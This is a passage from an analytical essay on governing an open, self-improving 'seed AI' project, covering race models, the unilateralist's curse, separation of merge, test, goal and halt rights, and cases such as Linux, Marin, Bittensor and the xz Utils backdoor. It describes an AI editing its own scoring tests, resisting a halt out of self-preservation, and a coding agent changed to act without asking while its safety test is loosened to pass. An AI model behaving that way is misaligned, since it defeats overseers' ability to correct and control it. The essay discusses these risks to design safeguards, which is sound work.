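- If everyone knows everything, the strongest team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the next team. That is just fast enough to make the runner-up give up the chase. If the two are nearly level, almost no safety is left.

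The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Capability range (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In all four cases, the safest arrangement is for teams to know neither their own progress nor their rivals'. Knowing everyone's progress is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, except in the last row, where teams can gain a lot by cutting corners and don't greatly mind losing. There, a weak team that knows only its own weakness gives up most of its precautions. With full information, the leader can see that it is ahead and that the runner-up doesn't care enough about losing to take a large risk.

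Open development narrows the range of capabilities and lets teams learn about one another, which in this model mostly increases the danger. It could also reduce the danger by encouraging teams to share discoveries and merge, which Armstrong and colleagues recommended as ways to reduce enmity and the number of competitors. An open project that persuades five would-be rivals to work on one official version removes four teams from the race, but it helps start a race if they fork the code and compete.

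The model leaves out a great deal, including teams' ability to change their safety level, call off the race or make agreements. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with human players that supports part of the model. Players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. Open code might ease this pressure by letting a trailing team copy the leader's work, but the leader would then have more reason to hurry.

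### When hiding progress makes restraint harder

A newer model leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and a wider gap never reduces that risk.

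A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate *β*. If both firms race instead of keeping to the pace of safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Keeping to that pace is worth at least as much to them as racing when the effective risk of disaster is at least as large as this gain in growth. For example, if racing would add five percentage points a year to profit growth, the effective risk must be at least 5 percent a year.

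Both firms race when the risk is low enough. When it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer a stable outcome, but restraint is. At risk levels in between, either can happen, and two firms that would both prefer restraint may still race because each expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The longer a capability stays hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. Information helps in this model because each firm can keep watching the other and speed up if its rival cheats. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader learns how close its rival is and then makes a single choice.

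This is a good argument for openness about capabilities, which firms can provide without publishing their code. An open project benefits less from such openness than one might expect, because everyone can see the official version's progress, but a private fork can copy each public improvement and hide its own. The model also includes only two firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) found that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

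### The unilateralist's curse

Openness could cause trouble even if nobody were racing and everyone meant well. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one, a landowner named Thomas Austin, to think it a good idea. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and in a large group that member is probably too optimistic.

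Suppose that running a new version of a seed AI would be a mistake, and that each of *n* independent groups has a 1 percent chance of running it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10 percent for 10 groups and 63 percent for 100. The choice comes up again with each major version. If 10 groups each face 20 such decisions, the chance of at least one mistake is 87 percent.

Each group's chance of misjudging a harmful action may be higher than one percent. In an example by Bostrom and colleagues, an action does moderate harm, and each group's estimate of its value has a random error about as large as that harm. Each group then has a 16 percent chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit, and with only four groups, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50 percent.

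These figures are correct only if the groups make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely in an open project. The groups read the same discussions, use much of the same code and may ask the same AI models for advice. Suppose 100 groups fall into ten clusters of ten, and everyone in a cluster always reaches the same verdict. There are then only ten independent judgements, so the chance that anyone goes ahead drops from 63 to 10 percent, but if one group goes ahead, the other nine in its cluster do too.

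Forks, by contrast, raise the figure. People often start a fork because they disagree with the maintainers, so the groups with their own copies aren't a random sample of careful judges. If ten of the 100 groups have a 10 percent chance of wrongly going ahead and the rest have 1 percent, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 86 percent. The figure depends on how many groups can run a dangerous version, not on how many people contribute. A thousand people may read the code, but few may have enough computing power to run a very large model.

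Sensible groups could allow for the curse, since a group that finds itself alone in wanting to act has some evidence that it is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that, under their assumptions, a group should act only if it estimates the benefit to be above 0.54 when there are two groups, or above 1 when there are four (the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1). *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* develops this reply, treating the curse as a problem for people who ignore their own fallibility. The reply suggests that the simple formula is too pessimistic for groups that know about one another, but it doesn't help with a group that attributes the others' restraint to cowardice.

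Society already has ways of coping with people who act alone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thought the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three categories. An open project's gates could serve the same purpose as the drug trials, but anyone who forks the project can remove them.

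*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone is usually a good thing. Bostrom and colleagues raised the same objection, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the people who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answered that such successes may be more memorable than failures. In a seed AI project, a ban on forks would also stop someone acting alone to add a safeguard that the maintainers had refused.

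Their suggested remedies include pooling information, voting and deferring to an existing authority. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused some genetic engineering experiments until a conference the next year could agree on guidelines. This would be harder for an open project, because its maintainers may not know who has a copy.

### Keeping people involved

Some researchers care more about whether people stay involved in the work than about who can see it. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argued against aiming for AI that improves itself without people. They proposed "co-improvement", which means building AI to do research with people, from choosing problems to designing experiments and analysing errors. Developers would create benchmarks for research collaboration and train models to do better on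 them.

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, expected AI development to be faster and safer if people took part in each step than if AI improved itself autonomously. They expected it to be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer because people would have more chances to change direction. They argued for this position but didn't test it in an experiment. The safety claim is more convincing. OpenAI's agents still needed human help for most of their successes on longer tasks in 2026, so people speed up the work for now, but Weston and Foerster expected AI to outpace people at more and more of it.

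Goertzel and Pitt had made a similar recommendation in 2012 but were less optimistic about speed. They wanted the early stages of self-improvement to be fairly slow and to involve many people, and they accepted that the system might otherwise improve faster. If they are right, a fork without that human involvement will eventually overtake the original project.

Co-improvement doesn't require open development, since a closed company can employ researchers to work alongside its models. An open project can draw on far more people, but its organisers know less about contributors' competence and motives. Weston and Foerster favoured published, reproducible research and observed that several industrial laboratories were moving away from it. They accepted "managed openness", meaning limits on publication where publishing would do harm, but agreed with earlier researchers that companies shouldn't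 use fear of misuse as an excuse to protect their competitive position.

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune, who co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, gives three reasons for building self-improving AI. He thinks the benefits, such as curing diseases, outweigh the dangers. He thinks somebody will build it anyway, so people who care about safety should be among the builders. He also thinks self-improving methods can make AI safer, and cites his own work on programs that automatically search for other models' failures.

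The argument that self-improving AI is inevitable is the weakest, because every team can use it. In the race model, another careful team usually increases the danger unless it replaces a less careful one. Even if self-improving AI is coming, its date isn't fixed. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities to give safety research time to catch up. Other company leaders supported him, and Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking for the tools to make a slowdown possible. They also note that some critics fear government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies.

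Clune's point about safety tools is stronger and fits Bostrom's advice to share safety methods. None of the three reasons depends on whether Clune's company works in public.

### Secret work inside companies

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) wanted public opinion to be overwhelmingly against secret, large-scale AI projects.

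Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, objects to full autonomy as well as secrecy. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he called the move towards full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". By this standard, an open project with the same aim would be just as bad. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, took a calmer view in the same article. He said that developers have for years used older models to help build newer ones, and that earlier attempts to have AI improve AI had brought only minor gains.

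Closed companies release some information. Anthropic published a figure for how much research its model leads, and Fortune reports that this gave the public and other laboratories some insight and encouraged competitors to publish similar figures. But a closed company chooses what to release, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

A company could answer many of these critics without opening its code. It could publish its plans, its safety methods and the capabilities of its strongest internal models, and let outside inspectors see those models. Rivals could then check whether it was keeping to an agreed pace, and the company wouldn't have to give a working system to everyone who wanted to fork it. This would do less to satisfy people who object to a private company making the decision at all.

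### How the risks compare

The table compares an open project that publishes its code and weights as it goes with a closed one that publishes neither.

| Risk | Where it is worse | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger submits a harmful change | Open | Anyone can submit one |
| A hostile group gets a working system | Open | It can copy one; from a closed project it must steal one or recruit an insider |
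| Someone removes the safeguards and carries on | Open | Maintainers have no authority over forks |
| The leader can't afford to pause for safety work | Open | Rivals start from nearly the same version |
| One well-meaning group wrongly goes ahead | Open | More groups are able to |
| Many systems fail in the same way | Open | They share code and weights |
| The team overlooks flaws because everyone thinks alike | Closed | Fewer outsiders can examine or test the system |
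| The people in charge use the AI for themselves | Closed | Outsiders can't see what they are doing; a small fork could also try it |
| Governments and the public are caught unprepared | Closed | The company decides what to reveal |
| A developer secretly breaks an agreement to slow down | Closed | Rivals find out late; private forks of open projects cause the same problem |
| Developers cut safety to win a race | Both | Openness brings rivals closer together, while secrecy makes restraint harder to check |
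| A bad change weakens the checks on later changes | Both | This comes from self-improvement itself |
| Nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do | Both | Publishing weights doesn't make them readable |
| Developers leave people out to go faster | Both | Either kind of project may gain speed by it |

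## Deciding who may change what

The maintainers of an open project can't govern its forks, but they can decide who has authority over the official version. They should do this before they accept any work. Once contributions arrive, every proposed rule will help or hurt somebody's change, and people will argue for or against the rule on that basis.

### Five rights

Authority over a seed AI project consists of at least five separate rights.

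| Right | What the holder can do | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Submit a change, a test or an objection | Anyone, including the seed AI |
| Merge | Put a change into the official version | Maintainers |
| Change the tests | Decide what a change has to pass | A separate group that merges nothing else |
| Change the goals | Rewrite what the system is meant to do | People who represent those it will affect |
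| Halt | Stop the official system and all merging | Any one of several people |

Someone who can both merge changes and edit the tests can merge any change by first making the tests easier to pass. If the same person also controls the goals, they can redefine a failure as a success. And if nobody else can halt the project, others can complain but can't do much about it.

Majority rule has the same problem. If 600 of 1,000 contributors want faster progress, they will win the votes on a risky change, on the test that blocks it, and on whether to stop, so the three votes provide only one check.

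The right to halt should be easier to use than the others. Suppose three people hold it, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of recognising a dangerous version. If any of them can act alone, they stop 99 percent of dangerous versions, but if two must agree, they stop only 90 percent. The same effect causes the unilateralist's curse, in which a group is more likely to take a harmful action when any member can take it alone. Letting one person act alone also causes more false alarms. If each person independently mistakes 5 percent of harmless versions for dangerous ones, they stop 14 percent of harmless versions when any of them can act alone, and less than 1 percent when two must agree. A needless pause usually does less harm than a missed disaster, so it makes sense to let one person stop the project briefly and to require more people for a long halt.

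The seed AI itself should not be able to change its tests, change its goals or prevent a halt. A process that keeps whatever raises the score will also keep an edit to the scoring program that raises it, even if nothing in the process is trying to cheat, which is why autoresearch puts that file off limits to its agent. A system with a slightly wrong goal would judge every correction by that goal. Goertzel and Pitt cite Steve Omohundro's argument that an advanced AI will probably try to protect itself and preserve its goals, which is also a reason not to let it control whether it is halted.

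One objection is that the AI may eventually write better tests than people can. It can still propose tests, which people can try out before adopting. But if nobody understands the proposals any more, people's approval will be a formality.

### A lead maintainer or a committee

Linux, the core of an operating system used on most of the world's servers, has a single lead maintainer, Linus Torvalds, who started the project in 1991. Williams and Corbet (2026), in *Documentation*, describe more than 100 maintainers who each handle changes in their own copies of the code. Torvalds normally pulls those changes into the official version. He still has the final say on every contribution, according to TechSpot's *Linux gets a continuity plan for the day Linus Torvalds steps aside*.

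An attacker gains little from creating fake accounts under this arrangement, because supporters don't get votes. Deadlock is also rare, since one person can settle disputes. But anyone who deceives or coerces the lead maintainer gets past the last check, and contributors who think the maintainer is wrong have little recourse except to fork the code.

The other weakness is that the project could lose that person. Slashdot's *Kernel Community Drafts a Plan For Replacing Linus Torvalds* describes Linux as having a "bus factor" of one, meaning that a single person's exit could disrupt it, although Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, would almost certainly take over. Others handled one release in 2018, so the project has had some practice. Under the continuity plan, which names no successor, an organiser has 72 hours to open a discussion among senior maintainers, and the group has two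 weeks to announce what happens next.

Two weeks is quick for an operating system, but an agent running five-minute experiments back to back could try about 4,000 changes in that time. A seed AI project would therefore also need a rule that no change the AI makes to itself is accepted while nobody holds the right to merge.

The developers of the programming language Python replaced a single leader with an elected committee. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, gave up the final say in July 2018 after a bitter argument over a small addition to the language. The core developers spent five months choosing a new system and elected their first five-member steering council in early 2019. No more than two members may work for the same employer, which makes it harder for one company to take over. If one member leaves, the other four can carry on, and the core developers can remove the whole council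 by a two-thirds vote. Existing core developers vote on new ones, so outsiders can't quickly join in large numbers and control the elections.

Committees can still deadlock. In 2014 the eight-member technical committee of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, split four to four over which program should start the system's services, and the chair decided it with a casting vote. An odd number of members makes ties less likely but doesn't ensure that the losing side accepts the result.

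### Marin's open laboratory

Marin is an open laboratory that builds language models from scratch and invites anyone to contribute a new model design, dataset or evaluation. Its staff work for a nonprofit, Open Athena, so it is also an example of control by a foundation. Marin's guidelines take an experiment through five steps:

1. Someone opens a public page describing the experiment and predicting the result.
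2. They submit the code, with a very small trial run and an estimate of what the full experiment will cost.
3. A reviewer examines both the code and the trial's result.
4. If the reviewer approves, the full experiment runs.
5. The results and analysis go on the original page, next to the prediction.

The review comes before the project spends most of the money, and the prediction makes it harder to pretend afterwards that a disappointing result was the aim. The small trial is a weaker check. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a numerical fault that occurred in about one training step in 10,000, in about one run in ten. A short trial would almost certainly miss it. Another part of the design looked fine until the team raised one learning rate by 20 percent, and the largest spikes in the size of the training updates grew from about 6 times the typical level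 to about 60 times. The team found such faults by using the hardware heavily for a month before launch and inspecting many plots by hand.

Marin's largest model, with 535 billion weights, finished its main training on 5 November 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public prediction of the model's score on a standard benchmark, and people could follow the run live. Dial reports that two earlier runs had finished within 1 percent of their predicted training error. These forecasts test whether the team understands its training process, but not whether the model is safe.

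Outsiders could watch all this and make suggestions, but staff made the main decisions. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) names the person who led each part. Larry Dial settled the final specification. Will Held ran the experiments that determined the training data mixture and built the evaluations that showed whether the recipe worked. A team of ten can hardly avoid such overlaps, but in a seed AI project, the person who chooses the data shouldn't also control the tests.

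Public tests help to some extent. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Marin's Snowball model was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size under Marin's published evaluation policy. If the policy had been private, the staff could have looked for a more favorable comparison without anyone noticing.

The foundation has made Marin less dependent on one person. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes an earlier model as built "with one hand on the helm" over a summer when the university was emptying. Marin then had one full-time employee, and co-founder David Hall couldn't take a holiday without staying in touch. After a year at Open Athena, Marin had ten full-time employees, who launched the 535-billion-weight model while Hall was away on holiday and then ill. Paid staff with clear roles can also settle disagreements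 without a vote.

A project controlled by a foundation is more vulnerable to capture by its funders. The charitable foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, paid for the 768 Nvidia chips used in the big run. A donor on that scale can influence the project without having a vote, because it can refuse to pay for the next run.

Marin's guidelines also describe a future AI agent that will help enforce them, which could save a lot of tedious work. In a seed AI project, though, the agent should not be able to edit the guidelines, especially if it runs on the model the project is improving.

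### A token vote that disappeared

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for AI work. In a token vote, influence depends on stake, the tokens that people have committed to the network. An earlier version of Bittensor's *Governance*, from 2024, describes a system in which three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, called the Triumvirate, made proposals that a senate of large stakeholders had to approve by a majority.

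The senate had twelve seats. According to Bittensor, each seat required more than 2 percent of all stake, including stake delegated by others, and when the seats were full, a newcomer could replace the member with the least stake by having more. Fake accounts give their owner no extra votes when votes are proportional to stake, but they can when every seat has an equal vote. Someone with a little over 14 percent of the stake could in principle have spread it over seven accounts and held a majority, unless larger holders displaced them.

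As of mid-2026, Bittensor's *Governance* says that developers have removed the senate and that there is no on-chain voting. Upgrades go through three keys belonging to Bittensor's Opentensor Foundation. So the best-known attempt to govern AI development by token has, for now, come under a foundation's control.

The arrangement led to a public quarrel in April 2026, when Covenant AI, the company behind the large decentralised training run Covenant-72B, left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the Triumvirate and making changes without consensus. TAO fell about 15 percent within two hours. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* cites a claim by Tao Papers, an apparently anonymous site, that Steeves was behind 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023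 and 2026.

These accusations come from one side of a dispute, and Steeves replied without addressing them. But Bittensor's own documentation confirms the more important point, that token holders had no vote on upgrades.

A planned replacement would separate the rights better. As Taostats describes it, up to 20 appointed people could make proposals, and each proposal would expire unless two of the three Triumvirate members approved it within seven days. Up to 32 leading builders and stakeholders would then have 48 hours to review it. They could enact it at once with 75 percent in favour or reject it with 51 percent against. The time limits would keep proposals from piling up, but losing two Triumvirate members would block every proposal. Bittensor had not deployed this system by June 2026, and warned that the review stage would add no check until someone filled its seats.

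Even a working token vote would be a poor way to govern a seed AI. Token holders profit when the network grows, and they would also decide how strict the safety tests should be. They could vote for a risky change and sell before anything went wrong. After Covenant AI left, Steeves proposed a partial remedy in which owners of the network's projects would lock up their tokens and everyone could see any unlocking well in advance.

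### What a fork does to authority

Each of these systems governs only the people who stay with the project. After Debian's tied vote, some of the losing side took the code and built Devuan, a version without the program they disliked. A fork gives its developers all five rights at once, including the right to halt. Yudkowsky recognized this problem when he planned his own open project.

People accept a decision they dislike when they would lose something by leaving, usually the project's name, computers or money. According to Dare, Steeves suspended payments to Covenant AI's parts of the network, removed its moderators' powers and retired its infrastructure. Maintainers could use the same powers against a contributor who insists on removing a safeguard, but also against a critic, so the person who controls the money shouldn't be the only one who decides when to cut it off.

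For training large models, access to computers probably matters most. Anyone can copy Marin's code, but copying it doesn't give them access to 768 chips. A project can therefore require changes to pass its tests before they run on its machines. This requirement is much less effective once the project has published trained weights, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

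In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a different structure, in which contributors keep separate models. They asked 236 researchers for models, received 61 and combined up to 32 at a time. The best combinations outperformed single models by up to 15 percent across 15 tasks. A contributor who loses an argument in such a system can withdraw their own model without having to copy everything else.

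Withdrawing a model may not remove its influence, though. Simple systems that send each question to one of the models are the easiest to undo, but they often got worse as more models joined. The three best methods trained the models further on what they had done together, so a model's effects could remain in the others after it left. Someone also chose the 32 models from the 61 by test score, so whoever controls the tests in such a system also decides who takes part.

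### Licences and names

A licence can't do much to keep a safeguard in place. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten points of the Open Source Initiative's definition, which include permission for derived works and no discrimination against fields of endeavour. A licence that forbids removing a safety test, or using the code for weapons, doesn't meet that definition. Some developers use such licences anyway. The BigScience project's licence for its BLOOM model, released in 2022, lists forbidden uses.

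Courts can enforce licence conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that breaking the terms of an open licence could infringe copyright. But the copyright owner has to find the offender and sue in a country where the claim will succeed, and it is still unclear how far copyright covers a model's weights.

Some open-source licences require people who distribute a modified program to publish their changes, which lets outsiders see if a fork has removed a test. A group that keeps its fork private usually doesn't have to publish its changes, and for a seed AI this is more worrying.

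The owner of a project's trademark can limit who uses its name. Torvalds owns the Linux trademark, for example. In 2006 Mozilla objected to Debian distributing a modified Firefox browser under the Firefox name, so Debian renamed its version Iceweasel and distributed it under that name for about ten years. A seed AI project could similarly reserve its name for versions that pass its tests. This would help users who want a tested version, but wouldn't stop anyone from running an untested one under another name.

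### Letting a crowd choose the goals

Skill at writing training code gives contributors no special claim to choose a seed AI's goals. Goertzel and Pitt wanted those goals to come from humanity more widely, through what they called coherent blended volition.

They developed it as an alternative to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which a specialised program would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They doubted that anyone could program this convincingly, or that people's extrapolated wishes would agree. In their version, groups with opposing views do the work themselves by exploring possible futures together in detail, as South Africans did in discussions about ending apartheid. The groups then build a set of values that keeps the essential parts of each view, and everyone has to agree that enough of their own view has survived.

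This is more demanding than taking an average, and it protects minorities better than a majority vote does. But it also gives every group something close to a veto, and Goertzel and Pitt offer no rule for what happens if one never agrees. They suggest that an AI could moderate the discussions and summarise people's views, but if that AI were the seed AI, it would be helping to write its own goals.

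Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, builds on their work by treating ethics as negotiation instead of a rule that one party applies. He describes a philosophy class that was asked whether a doctor should kill a healthy patient to save four others who each need a different organ. One student proposed taking organs from one of the four, who would die anyway, to save the other three. Cox argues that good negotiators look for options like this, which the original question left out. He concedes that negotiation can fail when one side is much stronger, which is a serious problem if that side is an advanced AI.

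*Collective Constitutional AI* describes a simpler process that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used in 2023 to draft a constitution for an AI model. A constitution here is a list of written principles that the model uses during training to judge its own answers. About 1,000 American adults voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software grouped participants by how they voted, and the researchers favoured statements with support across the groups. The researchers then merged duplicates and reworded the statements as principles.

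The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The researchers trained one small model on each. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. This suggests that public input needn't make a model less capable. The experiment provides little evidence about the rest of the world, since every participant was American, or about principles for a system that redesigns itself.

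Anthropic later added one principle from this work, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Its staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people from several countries in 2025 and changed some of its published rules for model behaviour in response. At both companies, the public could propose goals, but the company decided which to adopt. An open project could go further by promising in advance either to adopt any principle that passes an agreed threshold or to publish its reasons for refusing.

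Controlling the text of an AI's goals may not be enough. Goertzel and Pitt suggested that one of an AI's top goals should be to improve its understanding of the others. A system with that goal could come to interpret the same words very differently, so the people responsible for its goals also need to test how it applies them.

### A popular change that weakens a safety test

Suppose a seed AI's coding agent has to ask a person before it touches anything outside its own workspace. A safety test puts the agent in 200 situations where not asking would be quicker, and a version passes if it asks in at least 95 percent of them. A contributor submits a change that raises the share of coding tasks the agent completes from 61 to 66 percent. The new agent asks in only 170 of the 200 situations, or 85 percent, so the same submission edits the test to also count situations where the agent goes ahead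 and tells someone afterwards. That raises the count to 194, and the agent passes. Of the 430 contributors who vote on the submission, 400 are in favour.

A lead maintainer with all five rights could accept the whole submission that evening, and so could the majority. If different people hold the rights, the maintainers split the submission in two. The coding change has to pass the existing test, which it fails. The edit to the test goes to the people in charge of tests, who check whether the new version still catches dangerous agents. They have kept ten earlier agents that people caught overstepping their permissions. Nine of these agents fail the old test but only four fail the new one, so the people in charge of tests reject the edit.

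The contributor may still have a point if, say, 15 of the 30 situations that the agent failed involved harmless actions, such as reading a public web page. Without those 15, the agent asks in 170 of 185 situations, or 92 percent, which is still too few. The testers should also review the 170 situations where it did ask, because removing only failures would raise the score of any change.

Cox's advice is useful here because the change can be revised instead of being accepted whole or rejected. The contributor could have the agent ask its questions all at once, which might keep most of the extra speed. If the seed AI wrote the change, it could also propose this revision, but it would have no vote on the test.

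The 400 supporters could also fork the project and use the faster agent straight away. The maintainers can refuse them the project's name and computers, but users may still prefer the version that completes more tasks. If they do, the testers will come under pressure to give in. Publishing how both tests handled the ten bad agents would strengthen the testers' position, because users could see what they would give up for five more percentage points.

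## Admitting contributors and reviewing their code

An expert, a beginner, a fraud or a program acting on its own could submit a change like the faster agent's to an open project. The project then handles the submission in five stages. It decides whether to accept work from the contributor, decides how much to trust them, runs automated tests on the change, has a person review it, and turns the approved code into a working program for release.

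Each stage can catch what an earlier one missed, provided that no one person controls them all. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he lists curl's defences, which include human review, a large set of tests, AI tools that look for mistakes, two-step login for everyone who can merge code, and signed releases that outsiders can rebuild for themselves. A seed AI project would need at least as much protection, because its code includes the programs that check later changes.

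### Who may submit

In 2002 John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft, named the Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many. He argued that a network can hardly ever prevent this without a central authority to certify identities. An attacker with 50 accounts could approve their own changes, outvote honest members, get around a per-person limit on submissions or make a demand look popular.

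| Admission rule | Cost to an honest newcomer | Cost to a Sybil attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Open anonymity | None | Almost none |
| Email check | A minute or two | About the same for each account, and a program can do it |
| Vouching by members | Finding a member who will vouch, which is hard for people with no contacts | Useful work or persuasion for each account |
| Verified identity | Paperwork and lost privacy, and some people can't take part at all | A stolen document or a paid accomplice for each account |

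Banning bad accounts doesn't help much if new ones are free. Stenberg tried banning people who sent curl worthless AI-written reports, but they could open new accounts the next day, according to the Linux news site LWN.

In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer who maintains the terminal program Ghostty, released a vouching system called *Vouch*. According to its description, a trusted member adds a newcomer to a public list by leaving a comment, and the software can automatically close submissions from anyone who isn't on it. Members can also denounce a user, which blocks them. Hashimoto's reason was that the effort of understanding and changing a program had kept out most unqualified people for over 20 years, and AI tools had removed that effort.

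Projects can import one another's lists, so a newcomer who has earned trust in one project doesn't have to earn it again in another. But if one project vouches for an impostor, every project that imports its list does too.

Verifying contributors' identities makes a large Sybil attack harder and gives the project someone to hold responsible, but it also keeps out people who have good reasons to hide their names, such as employees whose companies forbid outside work. A seed AI project could reasonably ask for more proof of identity as a contributor's rights grow. Anyone could propose a change under a false name, but a person who wants to merge changes, or whose approval counts as a second opinion, would have to prove their identity to a trusted organisation, which could keep the name private.

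### Earned trust and the xz Utils backdoor

Identity checks can't reveal what someone intends to do, so most open projects rely on a contributor's record. An attacker exploited this reliance in xz Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in many Linux systems. Lasse Collin, the main designer of its file format between 2005 and 2008, was still maintaining the software without pay in 2021.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change on 29 October 2021. More good changes followed, and Collin began accepting them in February 2022. That April, an account called Jigar Kumar complained that Tan's work was taking too long to be accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. Another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version.

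Collin apologised for being slow. In June he explained that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that "this is an unpaid hobby project". Kumar told him that he was choking the project. Ens expressed sympathy about his health, but wrote that "the community desires more" and suggested that he hand over some of the work. By the end of the month, Collin was describing Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". Kumar and Ens left hardly any other trace online. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports a widespread belief that they were sock puppets, fake accounts created to push Collin into accepting help.

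By the end of 2022 Tan was merging changes to xz directly. The Intercept (2024) reported that the project's co-maintainers could add code without anyone's approval. In March 2023 Tan published a release, and two days later changed the settings of a Google bug-finding service so that its reports on xz went to Tan.

Tan added a backdoor on 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after that first harmless change. Part of it was in supposed test files, which reviewers can't read like ordinary code. Another part was in the release package but not in the public code. The backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on the targeted Linux systems without logging in.

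Debian's development version included the release two days after it came out. When Red Hat's systems began reporting memory errors in March, Tan published a misleading fix and then a new version of the backdoor. More accounts with no history urged Debian to adopt the new version.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating something else. Remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processor time. He warned Debian privately on 28 March and the public the next day. The first infected release had been out for about five weeks but had not yet reached the stable versions of Linux that most servers use.

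Tan had passed every stage by earning the trust of one exhausted maintainer. A good record is a reason to review someone's changes sooner, but it shouldn't exempt them from review. If xz had required a second person to approve each change and another to build each release, Tan would have had to deceive more people or run the other accounts too. A second approval is therefore worth little unless the project knows that a different person controls the second account.

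A seed AI project might find such an attack harder to notice. Freund knew roughly how long a login should take, but a self-improving system's speed and behaviour change with every version. Gaining maintainers' trust also takes less human effort now. Tan, whose real identity is unknown, did more than two years of real maintenance work, but an attacker could have AI agents do useful work under dozens of names and wait to see which of them the maintainers promote.

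### Whether many eyes find all bugs

Linus's law, the idea that many reviewers will find every bug, was part of Goertzel and Pitt's case for open development. Meneely and Williams (2009) tested it on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They used the project's change records to count the developers who had worked on each file, and checked which files had contained known security flaws. They also mapped which developers worked together, building on Meneely and Williams (2008) in *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities*.

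Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a known flaw as files changed by fewer developers. But Meneely and Williams also found some support for Linus's law. Files that separate groups had worked on were also more likely to have known flaws, which suggests that a mixture of people finds more flaws.

Replications found weaker links in the same direction. *Strengthening the Empirical Analysis of the Relationship Between Linus' Law and Software Security*, the 2010 follow-up, added the programming language PHP and Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Williams (2020) reports in slides on this work that files with six or more developers were four times as likely to have a flaw, and that vulnerable files had more developers in all three projects.

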